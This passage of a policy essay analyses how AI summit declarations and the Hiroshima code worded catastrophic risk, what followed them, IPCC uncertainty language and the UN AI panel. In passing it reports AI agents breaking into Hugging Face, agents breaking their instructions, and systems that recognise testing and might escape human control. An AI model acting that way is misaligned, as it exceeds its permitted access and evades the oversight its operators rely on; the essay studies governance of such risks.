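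Companies did somewhat better than ministers at keeping the commitments they made in Seoul. ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) names 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, that each undertook to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says many of them complied, though none presented its framework at the official event. Each company could keep its promise on its own, and anyone could check whether it had, whereas the ministers had made a collective promise that no single government was responsible for keeping.

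In November 2026 the signatories of the new Paris declaration credited the companies' commitments at Seoul with helping lay the groundwork for cooperation. They did not mention the ministers' promise on thresholds.

### The Hiroshima code

The G7's Hiroshima code has lasted longer. G7 leaders issued it on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, as a set of 11 voluntary actions for organisations developing advanced AI. It names some grave dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons and models that copy themselves, but presents them as risks for developers to check.

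In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who followed the code. According to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the leaders backed a reporting framework in their Apulia communiqué that year. The OECD tested the framework and launched it on 7 February 2025, the same day as the session on thresholds. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first companies to commit to it.

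Organisations in the Hiroshima reporting framework answer standard questions about how they assess risks, handle incidents and share information. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The framework makes companies easier to compare, but it does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and a company could truthfully report weak safeguards without breaking any rule.

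On 28 May 2026, the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version aimed particularly at small and medium-sized businesses. It called this the only global framework through which companies report on their efforts to make AI safe and trustworthy. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it. The OECD's (2026) list includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Meta are not on it, though organisations can submit reports at any time. Wider membership may spread good habits, but it does little to address the lack of rules for the few companies at the frontier.

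G7 digital ministers welcomed the new version, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. Less than three weeks later, G7 leaders met at Évian and adopted nine declarations. Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the Hiroshima process in the leaders' texts.

So far there is no clear sign that the framework has faltered since Évian, which suggests that leaders' wording did not strongly affect what happened next. The OECD still accepts reports, and in November nine governments cited the Hiroshima process as part of the groundwork for their own declaration. The framework does not need a mention in every communiqué because the OECD has staff who maintain it and a schedule for updating it.

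But five months is too short to rule out a slower effect. A company's managers might take the exercise less seriously if they think heads of government have lost interest. The number of frontier developers that report over the next few years will be a better test than the number of organisations that pledged in May. Hiroshima also had more high-level support than the Évian texts suggest. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by a group that monitors AI policy, records support from successive G7 presidencies, including France's in 2026.

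### The explanation from interests

The rival explanation is that powerful governments did not want international rules, and that this led to both the soft wording and the missing rules. The clearest evidence is *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), a speech in New Delhi. The head of the American delegation rejected both strong warnings and global governance in the same speech. He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear", and said that focusing policy on "speculative risks" protected established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy.

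Kratsios described international AI efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". This helps explain why the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which imposed no duties. The United States might not have signed if the text had included Bletchley's sentence about catastrophe, but omitting that sentence did not make the country any more willing to accept rules.

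Competition with China gives Washington another reason to avoid restraints. Norway's prime minister told Zeff and colleagues that he hears Trump saying the only thing that matters is beating China. This is his paraphrase, but it fits the rest of the American position.

Martin and Kelly (2026) dispute that competition has to end this way. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. A simple example with invented payoffs shows what this depends on. In the right-hand column, if either country races, there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses 30 points, an average loss of three points each.

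| What the two countries do | Payoff to the first country, no risk of disaster | Payoff with a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| The first races alone | 5 | 2 |
| The second races alone | 0 | −3 |
| Both race | 1 | −2 |

If there is no risk, a country does better to race whatever its rival does. With a 10% risk, it does better to hold back as long as its rival does too. The switch comes at a risk of about 7%. But even with a 10% risk (right-hand column), a country that expects its rival to race does better to race as well (−2 instead of −3). Each side would therefore need some way to check that the other is holding back.

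In this example, a government's view of its interest depends on how likely it thinks a disaster is, so warnings could lead to rules by changing that estimate. But a sentence in a summit declaration is unlikely to change a superpower's estimate, especially when its own diplomats helped write the sentence. Scientific findings or a serious accident would probably have more influence.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The events of 2026 partly fit this argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, leaders of 20 countries issued the Call for Control, but the United States did not join them. So far the incidents have changed some governments' demands more than they have changed what the two leading AI powers will accept.

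Many developing countries put access and skills first, and the New Delhi declaration reflects that priority by emphasising affordable access to AI and the infrastructure to run it. Kratsios offered financing for developing countries that buy American AI, and volunteers to help them use it. China is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to Tanner and colleagues. The month before, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

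Governments can create new international arrangements for AI even in a period of rivalry, but the ones they created most readily in 2026 were meant mainly to spread the technology or secure its supply chains. A developing country that hopes for cheap computing power from the United States or China may not want to use its influence to demand rules for American and Chinese companies.

However, "interests" can be used to explain any outcome, since one can always say that a government signed or refused a strong text because doing so suited it. The United States was also competing with China in 2023, yet the Biden administration accepted the word "catastrophic". The government and its view of the national interest later changed. The explanation is convincing only where there is evidence, apart from the text itself, of what a government wanted. Kratsios's speech provides that evidence for the United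 States, but China's motives are less clear.

### Testing the two explanations

If wording mattered most, strong warnings should generally have led to more action than mild ones, even when the same governments were involved. If interests mattered most, action should have depended on what the host and the major powers were willing to support, however strong the text was.

| Text | Warning | What followed |
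|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | A list of risks for developers to check | Voluntary reports, still running |
| Bletchley, 2023 | "catastrophic" harm | A regular scientific report and more safety institutes, but no rules |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | No grave risk named | A network of safety institutes |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | "severe risks" | A survey and a discussion, but no thresholds |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | Voluntary platforms, none specifically for frontier risk |

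The two Seoul texts are the most useful to compare because governments adopted them on successive days at the same summit. In the version republished by the Australian government, the leaders annexed a statement of their "shared ambition" to develop a network for the science of AI safety. They named no grave danger, and their promise was as tentative as the one ministers made the next day about risk thresholds. Governments went on to create the network but not the thresholds.

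Government scientists could form a network without restricting any company, and several institutes already existed or were being planned. Agreeing on thresholds was a very different task, because governments would have had to say when a model was too dangerous, which would clearly have affected its developer. This difference is strong evidence against the idea that governments failed to agree on thresholds because the warnings weren't vivid enough. But the leaders' group was also smaller, which probably made cooperation easier.

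The network later dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. Both kept working on tests of advanced models despite the softer names, which may have helped to protect the work from a less sympathetic American government.

Wording still matters. At Seoul, companies received a clear task and a deadline, and many met it. The OECD turned a voluntary code into regular reports after governments gave it the job. In both cases, the useful wording was operative, meaning that it assigned someone a task. But a government that opposes rules will usually oppose operative wording too, so what a drafter can write still depends largely on governments' interests.

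### What Bletchley achieved

Bletchley is the strongest case for the critics, because real institutions followed a text with an unusually frank warning. RUSI credits the summit with the expert panel behind the International AI Safety Report and a venue for companies' safety plans. The summit also encouraged other governments to found AI safety institutes like Britain's.

The order of events suggests that the declaration's wording played only a small part in creating the AI safety institutes and the scientific report. Britain had set up a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI months before the summit. Rishi Sunak announced Britain's institute several days before delegates arrived, and the United States announced its own as the meeting opened. The plan for a scientific report was circulating with the draft declaration in October, and Britain later supplied the report's secretariat.

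Britain therefore brought money, staff and a worked-out plan, and it also wanted strong language. It kept the summit small, with about 100 people from 30 countries, according to CSIS, compared with more than 1,000 from over 100 countries in Paris. The French government also had plenty of money for its summit, where it announced more than €109 billion in AI investment. Resources did not lead to work on frontier risk unless the host also wanted that work.

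The wording may have mattered more to governments that had no such plans in 2023. Signing the declaration committed them to understanding frontier risks, and a national institute was an obvious way to do that. China also signed, and around the time of the Paris summit it announced its own body in response to calls for a Chinese safety institute. But these governments could also have been copying Britain and the United States, or trying to join the new network.

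Budget papers could help to settle whether the Bletchley Declaration's wording led other governments to fund their own institutes. If officials in Tokyo or Singapore quoted the declaration when they asked for money, its wording helped. If they cited only the institutes that Britain and the United States had already founded, that example probably mattered more than the word "catastrophic".

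## How readers take hedged warnings, and what clearer wording looks like

A declaration that leads to no rules can still affect what people believe, so critics worry about false reassurance. Researchers could test this directly by giving some people the New Delhi declaration and others a version with a warning added, then asking both groups how likely they think a catastrophe is. Critics have mostly argued from the texts alone. The closest evidence comes from experiments on climate reports, official statistics and a guessing game, and none of it transfers perfectly to AI.

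### What people make of probability words

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. Other bodies use the same words differently. NATO's "likely" means 60% to 90%, according to the scales collected in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested whether ordinary people read words such as "likely" as the IPCC intends. The study used 25 samples of people in 24 countries, working in 17 languages. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, which reused the data, describes the method. Participants read eight sentences from an IPCC report, each containing "likely", "very likely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely". They then gave their lowest, highest and best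 estimates of the probability the report's authors had in mind.

People who read the IPCC's probability terms underestimated the high probabilities and overestimated the low ones. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% interpreted the terms as the IPCC does. The figure rose to 40% when the researchers supplied the numbers, but most people still misread the sentences.

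It matters where the numbers appear. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that a separate conversion table only slightly reduced the mismatch. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to put the range in the sentence itself and to let authors narrow it when they know more, as in "likely (65–75%)".

These results partly count against the charge of false reassurance. The estimates of AI catastrophe described earlier were all well below 50%. If an official text called such an event "very unlikely", readers would probably think it more likely than its writers did. They would tend to underestimate only findings stated as likely, such as that AI agents will very likely break some of their instructions.

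The summit drafters mostly wrote "may" and "could", which are not on the IPCC's scale. An event "may" happen whether its probability is 1% or 90%. *Can > Will*, a 2013 paper by the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Marie Filkuková, found that people use "can" for extreme outcomes but listeners think those outcomes are probable. If "could" works the same way, a hedged warning might alarm people more than intended.

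In July 2026, after the UN's scientific panel wrote that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", Allwork.Space presented the sentence as a warning in its headline, *UN Panel Warns Unchecked AI Progress Could Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This is only one headline, and editors have reasons to prefer alarming ones, but whoever wrote it clearly wasn't reassured by the word "may".

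### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials may also hesitate to admit uncertainty because they fear looking incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether that fear is justified in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with another 1,531.

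In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives their average ratings; higher figures mean more trust.

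| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference, but the verbal caveat clearly reduced trust in the number. It also slightly reduced trust in the writers, though this effect did not reappear in the second experiment. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found similar results with 10,519 people and COVID-19 statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). In their study, a range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source.

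In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues told some people that the unemployment figure could be "slightly" higher or lower, and others "somewhat" or "a lot". Readers noticed the caveat, but the choice of word made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the figure was.

These experiments suggest that vague caveats can weaken a warning by making people trust it less, and that governments risk little by giving a range. But the unemployment range was only about 5% either side of the estimate, and it described the present. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe concern the future, and well-informed people's forecasts can differ by a factor of 100. Readers may not respond as calmly to a range of 0.2% to 20%.

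### What readers conclude from silence

All these experiments concern openly stated uncertainty, but the Paris and New Delhi declarations don't mention catastrophe. How much a reader should infer from that omission depends on how often governments would leave out a danger they believed in.

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a grave danger. If there is no such danger, a declaration will leave the subject out 95% of the time. The table shows what the reader should believe after finding no warning.

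| Chance that governments would omit a real danger | Reader's belief after a silent text |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 95% | 10% |

A diplomat knows that one delegation can block a sentence, and that the host may have planned the summit around other subjects. For the diplomat, the last row is about right, so a text's silence about a grave danger should not change how worried they are. Someone who assumes that governments would speak up about such a danger is in the first row, and the silence leaves them much less worried. They can reason equally well and still disagree, because only the diplomat knows how governments write these texts.

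In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2021), the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested how people interpret silence by having pairs play a game. The first player saw a secret number and could either reveal it or say nothing. That player earned more if the second guessed high, while the second earned more for guessing accurately. First players mostly kept quiet about low numbers, but the guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback.

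Readers of summit declarations rarely get such feedback. But the players knew that someone was withholding a number, while a person reading a declaration about jobs and energy may never notice that it doesn't mention catastrophic risk. In that case the text leaves the person's opinion unchanged. It fails to inform the public, which is a milder fault than misleading it.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines suggest that a warning would have made readers see AI as slightly more dangerous, but the experiments did not test an official text that omits the danger.

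The charge of false reassurance is therefore more plausible against the New Delhi text than against the Bletchley text. The governments at Bletchley wrote "catastrophic", so readers don't have to infer anything from silence.

### How the climate panel words its findings

The IPCC has spent decades on a similar problem. Its scientists must describe uncertain dangers in words that nearly every government will accept. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, holds it up as a model for AI. The process works roughly like this:

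1. Governments agree on the outline of a report. They and other organisations nominate experts, and an elected bureau chooses the authors, balancing expertise, region, gender and discipline.
2. The authors assess published research. They try to settle disagreements by discussion instead of voting, and if they can't, the report may describe the competing interpretations.
3. For each main finding, they judge how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree. Together these give a level of confidence, from very low to very high.
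4. If they can justify a probability, they add a term from the fixed scale, such as "likely".
5. Outside experts and governments comment on successive drafts.
6. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, at a meeting that the authors attend. The authors check that each change is consistent with the full report, which the delegates accept as a whole without editing its sentences.

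The last step gives every government a veto over the summary, much like the one it has at an AI summit. But the summary is based on a long scientific report, and the report's authors are in the room. In 2014 governments removed several charts from a summary because they disliked how the charts grouped countries' emissions. The material remained in the full report, so anyone could see what had been cut. Readers of the New Delhi declaration have no comparable document to check it against.

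Fixed terms also show readers when a finding becomes firmer. In 2001 the IPCC said most of the recent warming was "likely" due to greenhouse gases. It called human influence the "very likely" main cause in 2007 and the "extremely likely" main cause in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Governments, including those whose economies depend on oil, approved each of these summaries line by line, so this process can produce blunt sentences when the evidence is strong. The summit texts on AI became less firm while the evidence grew.

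The method has a serious limitation for AI. Scientists could attach confidence levels to many findings, but they could rarely justify a likelihood term for catastrophe. They would often have to write "low confidence", which in the IPCC's usage means that the evidence is weak or experts disagree. A hurried reader could easily take it to mean that the event is improbable, so calibrated language can also reassure people falsely unless the same sentence explains the term.

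### Did the climate panel understate the danger?

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that climate assessments had underpredicted some important effects of warming more often than they had overpredicted them. They thought that professional norms such as restraint and scepticism pushed scientists towards less alarming estimates. Herrando-Pérez (2019) made a related argument about wording, that the IPCC's openness about uncertainty makes its reporting conservative.

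For example, the IPCC projected in 2007 that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. Those figures left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because the IPCC thought the research was too weak to support an estimate. The summary disclosed this, but a reader who remembered only "59 centimetres" would have taken it for the worst case. Adding a probability word would not have fixed this, because the caution lay mostly in what the figures excluded.

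One can object that Brysse and colleagues discussed selected cases instead of a representative sample of predictions. The IPCC has also erred in the other direction. The same 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the IPCC's 1990 report predicted faster warming than occurred, partly because it assumed higher emissions. An underprediction also doesn't prove that anyone was timid, since the models may have been poor at simulating ice.

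These objections weaken the claim of a general bias but do not refute it. The comparison suggests that AI assessments could have a similar bias, but it can't show how large that bias is. Researchers can check a sea-level projection against tide-gauge readings a decade later, but they can't yet check a prediction of AI catastrophe this way. An AI assessment could therefore be too mild or too alarming for years before anyone could tell which.

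### The UN panel's rules and its independence

Governments appointed the members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but its text does not need their approval. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", and in its preliminary report the panel claimed full discretion over the contents.

| | IPCC | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|
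| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | The panel |
| Agreement required | Consensus on the summary | "Broad consensus"; members need not endorse every point |
| Terms for uncertainty | A fixed scale | No fixed scale in the preliminary report |
| Time per assessment | Six to seven years | One year |
| Policy | Relevant, but not prescriptive | Relevant, but not prescriptive |

The panel's broad consensus rule lets members disagree with individual points, so a phrase can stay in the text even if some members object to it. If any one of the 40 members could remove a phrase, and each independently had a 5% chance of objecting, the phrase would survive only about 13% of the time.

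Its co-chair Maria Ressa nevertheless described a process that sounds much like diplomatic drafting. She told reporters at the July 2026 launch that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to a United Nations transcript. She said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they move towards a middle position, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result the minimum they all agreed on.

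That doesn't quite fit the rule about broad consensus. If Ressa is right, the panel may understate some risks for the reason Brysse and colleagues gave, even though no government edited the text. Haste could also have affected the report, which Ressa said the members wrote in about a month and a half. Inter Press Service's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* says the first comprehensive report will follow in 2027.

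Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make nearly the opposite complaint in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. The five researchers, from the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, ask why the panel gave so much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but say readers need to know how the panel chose and ranked its topics.

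Tucker and colleagues also argue that the panel has not shown its independence. The panel names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. Members must disclose their interests, but the report contains no individual declarations. Tucker and colleagues add that the panel's claims about capabilities depend heavily on evidence from AI developers and people close to them, even though the panel warns against relying on developers' own safety assessments.

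Tucker and colleagues call it unclear whether governments filter the UN panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries, but the panel's stated discretion over their contents largely answers that. Their complaint about undisclosed interests is harder to answer. The IPCC doesn't publish its experts' declarations either, but it does have a standing committee to review them, and Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to have one too.

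*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) went further, alleging close ties between the panel and donors who had financed companies the panel assessed. Such ties would be a reason for fuller disclosure, but they would not show that anyone had altered a finding. Tucker and colleagues say explicitly that their own findings are not evidence of capture.

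Their most useful proposal is for the panel's report to set out the competing positions, explain what counts as consensus, and use calibrated terms for the strength of the evidence. The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, but they found that the report played down the disagreements.

The panel's September brief on OpenAI's agents went some way towards this. It recorded that some experts find human extinction plausible while others "dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely", and that no reliable estimate exists. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) quoted this passage in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, but its fair account of the disagreement did not satisfy them because they saw the subject itself as a distraction. They thought the passage served to justify concern about AI models when companies' legal liability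 was already reason enough to act.

Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed something between the two models. The panel's reports would note dissenting opinions. To win political support, an advisory council could amend the wording, but only if two-thirds of its members approved each amendment. A lone objector could have recorded a dissent but not deleted a sentence. This would have protected inconvenient findings much better than the IPCC's procedure does, though a bloc of governments large enough to dominate the council could still have removed one.

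### Three ways to rewrite the New Delhi paragraph

In the original paragraph on secure and trusted AI, the signatories said it was important to understand "potential security aspects" but named no danger. The three versions below are illustrations, and no government is known to have proposed them. The predicted objections are inferred from positions that governments and critics have taken elsewhere. All three versions rely only on evidence available in February 2026.

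The first is a calibrated statement. Its confidence levels are placeholders, which an expert body would have to supply:

> Criminals and groups linked to states already use AI in cyberattacks (high confidence). Current AI systems cannot escape human control (medium confidence, because some systems can tell when they are being tested). Nobody can yet say how likely future systems are to escape it, and that uncertainty is not evidence that they are safe.

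This version gives readers the most information. It would also reassure people where reassurance was justified, since it includes a plain statement that the systems of the time could not escape control. The United States would probably object to the last sentence, because the head of its delegation complained in New Delhi about a focus on "speculative risks". Scientists might object if diplomats bargained over the confidence levels. Campaigners might dislike the second sentence because a company could quote it alone. Some readers would probably take "medium confidence" to mean a 50% chance.

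The second version records a disagreement:

> Some of us believe that advanced AI could cause mass deaths or escape human control, and that governments should prepare now. Others think this is very unlikely, or see access to AI and its present harms as more urgent. None of us has a reliable estimate of the probability.

With this wording, a delegation that dislikes the warning can add its own view instead of deleting someone else's, so delegations no longer all have to accept the same claim. The host would probably object most, since a summit declaration is meant to display unity. A government that had kept its opinion vague might not want journalists asking which group it belonged to. Safety campaigners could complain that "some" and "others" sound like groups of equal size when one might be far larger. Naming the countries in each group would answer that complaint but strengthen the diplomatic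 objections.

The third version refers to an expert assessment:

> We welcome the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that attackers already use AI and that safety tests can miss dangerous capabilities. At the next summit, we will each report what we have done in response.

The governments would only have to acknowledge that experts had assessed the science, not agree on it. The report was already on the programme. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) describes a 20 February session where Bengio discussed it with Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and others. But the declaration doesn't contain the word "safety", so it cannot have cited the report by name.

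The United States might have accepted the first sentence of this version but rejected the second, which creates a duty to report. Governments that had no part in choosing the experts might have been reluctant to welcome the report. Only about 30 countries nominated advisers to the first edition, far fewer than endorsed the declaration. Campaigners could object that the clause never mentions catastrophe, so people would have to open the report to learn about the gravest risks.

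Even so, this is probably the version most governments would have signed, especially without the duty to report. The Seoul ministers had already accepted a weaker form of it in 2024, when they noted the publication of the interim scientific report. To inform readers as well, a host could have added a sentence from the report on what experts knew about loss of control and attributed it to those experts.
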